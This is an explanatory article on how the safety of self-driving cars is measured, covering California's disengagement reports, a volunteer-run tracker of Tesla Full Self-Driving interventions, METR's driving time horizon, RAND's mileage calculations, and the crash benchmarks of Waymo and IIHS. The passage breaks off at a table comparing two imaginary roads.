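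The rule did not require companies to report tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation, or tests of any system below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports therefore excluded driving by Tesla's customers, who use a Level 2 system. They also excluded services running under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers, so they omitted most of Waymo's driving in the state.

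The last reports run from December 2024 to November 2025. Three of the results, from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, show how far apart the companies were:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro, Uber's robotaxi partner | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

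The DMV warned that the intervention reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Taken at face value, they would mean that Zoox's cars were three times as reliable as Waymo's and 94 times as reliable as Nuro's, even though Waymo's driverless service was far larger than Zoox's.

### Why nobody could compare the companies

Each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, as The Robot Report noted of the 2023 figures. Waymo simulated what would have happened if its test driver had not taken over, and left out the cases where nothing bad would have happened. In 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, Templeton wrote that this was probably the right approach and that he hoped other companies would adopt it, but at the time only Waymo had explained its method. A company with an equally good car would have looked worse than Waymo if it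 reported every takeover.

Even the DMV has described its rule in two ways. The regulation covered failures and takeovers needed for safety. When the DMV later explained why it was dropping the rule, it said companies had had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. Such a difference can greatly affect comparisons between companies. If Zoox had reported 43 more disengagements in the year, fewer than one a week, its figure would have matched Waymo's.

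The roads also differed. Waymo's rate improved from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000 in 2018, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), and later reached about 30,000. It then got worse in 2021, which analysts quoted by Inside Autonomous Vehicles attribute to San Francisco's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. In 2025 the rate was 19,234, still well below the earlier peak, although by then Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. As a measure of Waymo's progress, the rate moved in the wrong direction, partly because the count no longer included its public service, only test driving.

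A company that tells its test drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt will record more disengagements than one that lets the car continue until the danger is clear. Nuro's average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog, which was fighting a ballot measure backed by Uber, took this as a sign of poor technology. It may be, but harder streets or more cautious drivers would also lower the figure.

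Very large differences in disengagement rates could still be useful to an outsider, since a company whose drivers take over every few miles is clearly not about to remove them. Among the companies with the best rates, the figures had little predictive value. Cruise reported about 41,700 miles per disengagement in 2021, the second-best result in California, and two years later lost its permit to run cars without a driver.

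### What California counts now

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that ended the reports. Its reason, in California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, was that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had pressed for a narrower count that would leave out routine takeovers. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead, along with their crashes and total miles:

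- system failures, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably;
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot go on until someone retrieves it or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely;
- hard braking during tests, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour.

The new counts are better in two ways. They must now include system failures and immobilisations from paying services as well as tests. Hard braking also has a numerical definition (the car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second), so two companies should classify the same recording in the same way.

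Immobilisations also give some information about competence that a crash rate leaves out. A company has to report how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of its cars stopped at once, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A car that gets going again after advice from a remote helper does not seem to count as immobilised.

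The public has lost some of the best evidence of what a car would do alone, though. Suppose a car that is working properly misjudges a cyclist and the test driver brakes in time. The old rule covered such cases, but the new one requires companies to report malfunctions, and a company could argue that a bad decision by a working system isn't one. The hard-braking rule doesn't cover the driver's braking either, because it applies only while the car is driving itself.

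### The volunteers' count of Tesla interventions

Tesla does not publish its disengagements. The main public source of data on them is a website run by Elias Martinez, one of the first owners to test Full Self-Driving. *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that owners record problems on the car's screen as they drive, and that the site recognises its top contributors every week. Musk has cited the site as proof of progress.

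The website FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement as critical when the car's owner took over for safety, for example to avoid an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. A disengagement is non-critical if the car chose the wrong lane, was discourteous or merged badly, and a tap on the accelerator does not count as a disengagement. The owner has to judge what would have happened without the takeover, so one person may see a near miss where another sees a car that was about to brake anyway.

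The way the site gathers its data biases its figure in both directions. Owners can switch the system off before a junction that they know it handles badly, which makes the figure too high. Nervous owners who take over early make it too low. The sample is also small. The analyst Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, found data from only 387 volunteers, while Tesla had offered a free trial of version 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars.

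The mix of roads can change the average miles between disengagements more than any of these factors. When Musk praised the "exponential" improvement shown on the tracker in early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the figure for city driving had only risen from 21 miles to 40. Suppose a system needs help every 40 miles in cities and every 700 on motorways. If owners drive equal distances on each, it averages about 76 miles between disengagements. If nine-tenths of their miles are on motorways, the same software averages about 264.

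Roth took these figures from the tracker in June 2026:

| Version | Miles between critical disengagements |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14 | about 1,950 |

The last row combines many releases, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The figure for a single release can also vary. Hetzner gave about 340 miles for version 13.2.9 in July 2025, while Roth gave 395.

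The number of miles between critical disengagements can be unstable. It reached 9,300 city miles with version 14.1 of Tesla's software, then collapsed when Tesla released version 14.2 widely. Roth concludes that the software had not got worse, and that the peak came from a handful of drives by owners with early access. The small sample convincingly explains the peak.

Roth argues less convincingly against another explanation, that less experienced owners pulled the average down. Leaving out everyone with fewer than 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point, which Roth treats as negligible. But a rise from 99% to 99.5% would halve the failure rate. Fifty miles is also a low bar for experience, since an owner could drive that far in one afternoon.

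Owners' results vary widely too. SlashGear reported that Moss's car had a clean run of more than 20,000 miles. If it needed a critical intervention every 1,950 miles on average, the chance of a run that long would be about one in 28,000. Tesla has enough customers for someone to be that lucky. Moss's roads may also be easier than most, or he may tolerate more mistakes before intervening.

### When the count becomes a target

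When people judge a company by its disengagements, it has a reason to reduce them by means other than better driving. A writer at the law firm Fenwick pointed out that California's reports give companies an incentive to test on easier roads. Test drivers may also hesitate to take over, which can lower the count without any improvement in the car. Templeton notes that companies tell drivers to take over if they have any doubt, and that nobody should want them to be afraid to do so because of a government report.

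A low count can also mean that a company is learning little. In *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*, Urmson, writing as head of the self-driving company Aurora, said that too few disengagements show a lack of instructive situations. He wanted teams to use disengagements to check that the technology was being challenged enough. On this view, a team that moves to harder streets should expect its count to rise for a while, and a good manager would accept this.

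Companies that disliked disengagement counts still found them hard to ignore. In 2020 Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it "a myth" that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. According to the Detroit News, another Cruise executive later wrote that the company was proud of its improved report.

In May 2026, Tesla gave its customers a similar target, an on-screen counter of intervention-free miles, described in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. Taking over ends the streak, so some owners will put up with a wrong turn to keep it, and a few may wait too long to brake. If the tracker's figures improve after May, part of the improvement could come from the counter.

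### METR's driving horizon

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has used the tracker to compare driving with other skills. It works with a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a post from July 2025, estimates this for several kinds of work. For driving, METR counts an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task, and calculates the horizon in three steps:

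1. It takes the average distance between disengagements for each version of Tesla's software, leaving out versions with few city or motorway miles, and adjusts the figure to an equal mix of the two.
2. It turns the distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on motorways.
3. It multiplies the average time by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

The last step assumes a constant failure rate, as the calculations for clean drives do. If the average time between failures is k, a drive that lasts 0.69k has a 50% chance of finishing without one. For example, suppose a system averages 400 miles between disengagements, half in the city and half on the motorway. It covers the city miles in 6.7 hours and the motorway miles in 3.3 hours, so k is ten hours and its horizon is just under seven hours.

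METR found that Tesla's horizon was doubling about every 20 months, much more slowly than horizons in software, mathematics and scientific questions, which were doubling every two to six months. It found no sign that progress was levelling off in any field.

METR warns that the result for any single field is noisy, and that owners may use the system only where they know it works well. It considers it a bigger problem that Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla, does not publish the data METR would need. The trend therefore describes only Tesla's system, which is probably not the best one.

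A 50% success rate is also too low for driving. An AI that writes working programs half the time may still save labour, because someone can check each program and throw it away if it doesn't work. A car with a seven-hour horizon has a 50% chance of a disengagement in a day's driving, and if nobody is there to take over, some of those failures will be crashes. In a later post, METR accepts that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and says its benchmarks are too small to measure horizons at 99%.

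If a car fails at a constant rate, its horizon for a required chance of success p is k times the natural logarithm of 1/p, where k is the mean time between failures. With k at ten hours, the 99% horizon is six minutes and the 99.99% horizon is under four seconds. At the 700,000 miles between crashes that Hetzner gives for American drivers, the human 50% horizon would be about 12,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of ordinary driving.

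The choice of 50% does not change the trend, because all these horizons grow in proportion to k, so if one doubles in 20 months, the others do too. The trend's weakness is that it is based on disengagements rather than the crashes they may have prevented.

### From a gap to a date

It is tempting to extend METR's trend until Tesla's system matches human drivers. The sum needs a starting point, a target and a rate:

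years = log₂(gap) ÷ doublings per year

The gap is how many times safer the system must become to match human drivers. A reasonable starting point for 2025 is 464 miles between critical disengagements, which lies between the 493 miles Electrek reported early in the year and the 342 miles it reported for a later version. If humans drive 700,000 miles between crashes, the gap is about 1,500-fold.

That would be the gap if every critical disengagement had prevented a crash. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving software, in effect assumed this when he said that miles per critical intervention would have to match human miles between collisions. But some owners take over when the car would not have crashed. If about two in three disengagements prevented a crash, the gap is 1,000. If only one in 150 did, the gap is 10.

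A gap of 10,000 is also possible, but this share can't account for it because the share can't exceed 100%. Either the system would have to fail more than six times as often on ordinary trips as on the trips that owners record, or the public would have to demand a car more than six times as safe as a human driver.

The tracker's 2026 figure of 1,950 miles is 4.2 times the starting point, so each gap shrinks by that factor. Roth's fit to the newer data also gives a faster rate, one doubling every 0.97 years. The results are:

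| Gap in mid-2025 | From 2025, at 0.6 doublings a year | Gap in June 2026 | From 2026, at 0.6 doublings a year | From 2026, at Roth's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 years (2031) | 2.4 | 2 years (2028) | 1 year (2027) |
| 1,000 | 17 years (2042) | 240 | 13 years (2039) | 8 years (2034) |
| 10,000 | 22 years (2047) | 2,400 | 19 years (2045) | 11 years (2037) |

Another year of data has brought every date forward, but the dates still range from 2027 to 2045. They depend on the logarithm of the gap, so each tenfold uncertainty in the gap adds 5.5 years of uncertainty at METR's rate and 3.2 at Roth's. Nobody outside Tesla knows the gap to within a factor of ten, so nobody can tell from the tracker whether the date is next year or well into the 2030s.

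The growth rate is nearly as uncertain. At 0.6 doublings a year, 464 miles would have grown to about 700 by mid-2026, but the tracker showed nearly three times that. From version 10 in 2022 to version 13 in 2025, the figure grew at slightly more than half a doubling a year, close to METR's estimate, though it hardly changed between the releases that Roth chose from versions 11 and 12. After version 13, it more than quadrupled in about a year. Because growth is this uneven, the estimated rate depends on where an analyst ends the series.

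Extending any of these rates also assumes that each tenfold improvement takes as long as the last, which is a form of Karpathy's untested rule. At METR's rate, a tenfold improvement takes 5.5 years, at least twice as long as Karpathy remembered it taking at Tesla.

Roth bases the target on Waymo instead of human crash rates. By Roth's account, Waymo had reached roughly 30,000 city miles between disengagements when it removed its safety drivers. Roth converts this to 48,000 miles on all roads, nearly 25 times the tracker's figure, and predicts that Tesla will get there around 2031, with a range of 2030 to 2033. That range is too narrow, because Roth's own prediction interval for the tracker's figure spans about a factor of 100 by 2032, which equals more than six years of progress at one doubling every 0.97 years. The comparison also shares California's problem of definitions, because Waymo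 left out disengagements that its simulations showed to be harmless, and Tesla's volunteers cannot do the same.

Roth calculates a ratio of 2,700 critical disengagements per crash by dividing the 5.3 million miles that Tesla reports between major crashes by the tracker's 1,950 miles between critical disengagements. But Tesla's figure counts crashes that happened with a human supervising. Using the ratio to predict crashes without supervision assumes that the human never prevented any, and gives back the same 5.3 million miles.

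Tesla could estimate the real share by simulating what each car would have done if its owner had not taken over, as Waymo did. The result would depend on how the simulated traffic reacts, but even a rough estimate would remove much of the spread in the table.

The cars that Tesla already runs without a safety monitor provide a cruder check. They drove 558,000 miles in their busiest week. If they made critical mistakes as often as the tracker suggests, an owner would have taken over about 290 times in that week. Tesla has to report its crashes to the federal government, so if many of those mistakes had ended in a collision, the crash record would show it.

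## Judging a crash record

Crash records avoid the main weakness of intervention counts, because nobody has to guess what a car would have done if no one had intervened. They can also be compared with human crashes, which police and insurers record. But serious crashes are rare, so a company's cars have to drive a very long way before their record means much. Analysts also have to decide which human drivers to compare the cars with.

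### RAND's three questions

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles of driving would be enough to judge the safety of autonomous cars. Google's test cars had then driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles, too few to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths. The paper used the American rates for 2013 as benchmarks, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. It asked three questions.

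1. How many miles without a failure would show that a system's failure rate is no higher than the benchmark? This is the sum for a clean drive, with any level of confidence C in place of 95%. If F is the chance of a failure in any one mile and R = 1 − F, the distance is

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

2. How many miles would measure the failure rate to within a fraction δ of its true value? If λ is the rate the tester expects, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence,

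n = (z ÷ δ)² ÷ λ

The term (z ÷ δ)² is the number of failures the tester has to see. For a precision of 20% it is 96.

3. How many miles would show that the system is better than human drivers by a given margin? If H is the human rate and λ the system's true rate,

n = λ × [(z₁ + z₂) ÷ (H − λ)]²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

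Take deaths in the first question. F is 1.09 in 100 million. At 95% confidence the formula becomes the 3/n rule for clean drives, and 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is 275 million miles. The full set of results is:

| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, to match the human rate | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
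| To show a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before putting them on sale. Part of that conclusion is now out of date, because Waymo (2026) reports driving 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles takes 16 months, and the mileages in the injury and crash columns take less than a year. But 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years, so no existing fleet could show a modest improvement in deaths.

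The figure of 275 million miles also applies only if nobody dies. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for records with failures, one death raises the distance to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 580 million. A lower confidence level shortens the distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

Waymo's published total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million, but Waymo has not passed RAND's test. The test requires miles without a death, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. The benchmark is also for a different kind of car. RAND's Kalra and Paddock used death rates for the whole country because they were calculating for Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere, and they note that any other kind of vehicle needs its own human benchmark.

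### Building a human benchmark

Even the national death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which Kalra and Paddock attribute largely to better vehicle design. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. At this higher rate, a system would need only 224 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers.

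A city taxi's crash record should be judged against a local benchmark. To build one, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where its taxis run, leaves out freeways, and counts only passenger vehicles. It then makes three more choices that greatly affect the result.

A taxi company reports every crash that any of its cars is in, so its record should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. RAND's figure of 190 crashes per 100 million miles is the lower rate. A fleet that crashed as often as the average vehicle would look about three-quarters worse than average if it were compared with RAND's figure.

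Next, Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for where its taxis drive. Suppose people have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.6. A taxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 5, because that is how often people would crash if they drove where the taxis do. Waymo does this calculation with small map cells, weighting each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

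Finally, Waymo adds crashes that were never reported to police. A federal agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. This raises its benchmark for injury crashes in all areas from about 2.56 per million miles to 3.77. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national average, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may vary by city. It doesn't make this correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported.

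Some differences remain because nobody has the data to adjust for them. People crash more often late at night, but the mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. The areas it covers have no appreciable snow, so the comparison does not include driving in snow.

### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo's June release covered more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March. Compared with human drivers, it had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 82% fewer in which an airbag fired and 82% fewer causing any reported injury. Waymo updated the figures in September, with another three months of driving:

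| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 |

The last two columns follow from the percentages and the number of crashes that Waymo says it avoided. They include every crash, regardless of fault. The advantage in serious crashes is now 95%, and the advantages in the other two categories have stayed at 82%.

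The results by city are more surprising:

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |

The human rate more than triples between Phoenix and San Francisco, but Waymo's rate hardly changes. Waymo's rate is highest in Los Angeles, where the human rate is lower than anywhere except Phoenix. The percentages therefore depend more on how badly people drive in each city than on how well Waymo does, and a city's human crash rate is a poor guide to how hard the city is for Waymo's cars. Atlanta's figure is based on only about seven Waymo crashes, so it could change a lot.

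All these figures pool every version of Waymo's software. Most of the miles are recent, so the record mainly describes recent versions, but a bad release might not show up in it. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks before Waymo withdrew it, it would add about five crashes to the 183, too few to notice in the total.

### The insurance institute's count

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied every crash that companies reported to the federal government under rules for automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024.

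Until 2025 those rules covered almost any contact, including a gate arm touching a car, whereas people rarely tell the police about a scratch. Waymo adjusts the human figures upwards to allow for this. Teoh and colleagues instead cut the list of robotaxi crashes down:

1. They merged duplicate reports, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed those that were not on public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a human was driving. After they had also dropped two reports with no usable description, 736 were left.
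3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

Of the 736, 159 (22%) passed, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

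The method probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it was. Police were involved in only 68% of the crashes that the researchers marked as certainly reportable, and in 42% of those they marked as possibly reportable.

Austin was the exception, with 3.60 Waymo crashes per million miles against 3.48 for human drivers. The paper reports this as 3% higher, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports it as 4%. But Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles in the city and had two crashes, against an expected 1.9 for human drivers. One fewer crash would have put its rate 48% below theirs. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, so the higher early rate was almost certainly due to chance.

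Estimates of Waymo's safety in San Francisco vary widely with the human benchmark used. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate there only 35% lower than the human rate, but they compared cars that stayed within the city with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Their human rate for injury crashes was 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is just under 50% higher than theirs, which is about what Waymo's correction for unreported crashes adds. Most of the gap in San Francisco must therefore come from Waymo's weighting by place, so the claim of 90% fewer injury crashes there depends heavily on that weighting being right.

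Even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, its overall injury crash rate would be 55% lower than the human rate. That comparison would set Waymo's own broad count of injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, against the institute's uncorrected human rate of 1.49.

### Tesla's record

No comparable study of Tesla is possible yet. According to Electrek, Tesla had driven only 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have had about 1.2 injury crashes on average over that distance. They would have had none 29% of the time, so even a record with no injury crashes would have been weak evidence of safety.

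Tesla's fleet has grown since, and about 920,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that it was no worse than human drivers in Austin. At the pace of its best week, the fleet would cover that distance in less than two weeks. But no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) found that Tesla had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but that it redacts nearly every important detail from its crash reports, including the description of what happened. Without descriptions, outsiders can't sort the crashes as the institute did. Nor can they check how many of the mistakes that Tesla owners record would have ended in a collision.

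Raw crash counts can't show how safe a company's cars are, because they leave out miles driven and crash severity. Waymo was in 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-vehicle crashes reported from June 2025 to July 2026, according to *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas lawyer's page. But Waymo also drove far more driverless miles in America than anyone else, and in 41% of the collisions it reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour.

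### Objections to Waymo's record

Waymo selects the outcomes, builds the benchmark and supplies the mileage for its own safety studies. The institute's study is only partly independent, because it used Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions written by the companies. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. Still, exaggerated mileage is unlikely to explain the result. Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the average human driver's, and it also reports its Californian miles to the state.

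The count of serious crashes is the easiest to question because it is so small. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report classes someone as killed or incapacitated, and leaves out crashes whose reports it can't get. Reyes found four Waymo crashes between June 2025 and July 2026 that federal reports label as serious with hospitalisation. Even if all four belonged in the count and Waymo had included none of them, the count would rise to seven, 88% below the 58 expected.

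**Many of the cars are empty.** Nearly half of Waymo's Californian miles carry no passenger, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 driverless crashes the institute counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Six of those 31 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with people aboard. If the rate had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Raising Waymo's current injury rate in the same proportion would cut its advantage from 82% to about 75%. Airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's advantage in airbag deployments is also 82%, so empty seats explain little of its advantage.

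Waymo's crash record may look better because its streets are easy. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. Weighting the benchmark by place partly addresses this, since the human drivers in it use the same neighbourhoods, but within a neighbourhood Waymo can still send its cars around an awkward junction that people use every day.

**Waymo's cars can cause crashes that other drivers are blamed for.** If a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the driver behind will usually be held at fault. Understanding AI read the reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or fired an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and in a couple of these the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo hitting someone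 in a way that might have been its fault. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour.

The share of 48 in 78 can't show that Waymo attracts such crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that when the rate of one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, the other types together make up a larger share. Waymo has had 15 injury crashes at junctions, against 404 expected, and rear-end crashes make up much of what is left. It is better to compare how often other drivers run into Waymos with how often they run into each other. Teoh and colleagues found that they ran into Waymos 40% less often, though with only 13 cases the difference could be due to chance. If odd braking does cause some crashes, Waymo's better driving in other respects seems to more than make up for them.

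When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that nobody hit. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Only two of the 78 crashes were of this kind, so including them would change little, but Waymo may never hear of some crashes that happen behind its cars.

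Insurance claims reflect fault more directly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety aids, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

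**The average driver is a low bar.** The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this benchmark doesn't make a car safe, and that it's also legitimate to ask how the car compares with a careful driver. Analysts can't answer that question well, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

### What can be said about deaths

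At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. At the 2022 rate they would have caused 3.6. Both rates include freeways and country roads and count people killed instead of vehicles involved, so the institute's data give a closer comparison. On the surface streets of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's distance.

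Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes over the same miles. The first, in San Francisco in January 2025, was a multi-vehicle collision that NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In the second, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then struck the rider. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, came after the period covered and in a city that Waymo's figures don't yet include. According to a preliminary police account, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo.

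Waymo's two fatal crashes are two-thirds fewer than the six expected of average drivers over the same distance, but this is weak evidence that Waymo is safer. Drivers no safer than average would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and the 95% range for Waymo runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than average to 21% more. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion, and it publishes no separate figure for deaths. The evidence that Waymo is safer than sober drivers is weaker still. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, and removing that share would leave about 3.5 of the six.

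A 95% fall in serious crashes also doesn't imply a 95% fall in deaths. If deaths had fallen that much, Waymo would have expected about 0.3 fatal crashes, and the chance of two or more would be only about 4%. Deaths may have fallen less because a cautious car avoids causing them but can't always escape other people's dangerous driving. In all three cases the early accounts put most of the events outside Waymo's control, though Reyes notes that nobody has made a final finding about the cause. Alvarez (2026) had declared Waymo not at fault four days after the Dallas crash, in the headline *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

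Simulation supports the same conclusion. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but crashes caused by people can't include new kinds that only a machine would cause. A Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road while pulling over, which few human drivers would have done.

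More miles could settle the question soon. If Waymo's cars have had no further fatal crash in the five areas, Waymo's advantage would become statistically clear at about 330 million miles, which it probably passed in the autumn. One more fatal crash would move that point to about 400 million. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that two Waymos were in a crash in November that left one person with life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts vehicles rather than crashes, so a crash like this could add two to the total.

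### What a good record establishes

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars perform acceptably on the surface streets of five American urban areas. They are in injury crashes far less often than the people who drive there. The record reflects the whole service, including its remote helpers, choice of streets and freedom to stop when conditions are bad.

A crash record doesn't describe everything that can go wrong on a trip. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly without the car hitting anything. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami reported that a Waymo had reached the edge of its service area and stopped across a freeway entrance for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it. The incident doesn't appear in any crash rate because nobody crashed.

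The record also doesn't measure how hard it would be to drive elsewhere. The weighting by place is meant to cancel out the difficulty of the streets, so the comparison shows only which driver does better on them. A figure of 82% fewer injury crashes could come from some of the easiest streets in the country or some of the hardest.

Waymo's injury rate stayed low as it moved from Phoenix to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which is some indirect evidence that its method carries over between large cities without snow. A forecaster could reasonably expect similar results in Nashville or San Diego. The record gives almost no basis for a forecast about Denver in January or a gravel road in Vermont. Comparing Waymo with human drivers will also be harder there, because annual mileage figures don't show how far people drive on Denver's snowy days.

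## Estimating how many rare situations are still unseen

Waymo's crash record shows how its cars handled the situations they have met so far. Their safety over the next hundred million miles also depends on how often they meet new kinds of hazard. Nobody can list these hazards, but statisticians can often estimate how common they are from a careful record of the known ones.

### Two roads with the same hazard rate

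Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, explains the problem with a contrast that works well as two imaginary roads. On both, a car meets a hazard every 10,000 miles, and engineers fix each kind of hazard for good as soon as a car has met it. The short-tailed road has 100 kinds of hazard, and each comes up once per million miles. The long-tailed road has 100,000 kinds, and each comes up once per billion miles. Ten million miles of testing on each road gives these results:

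| | Short-tailed road | Long-tailed road |
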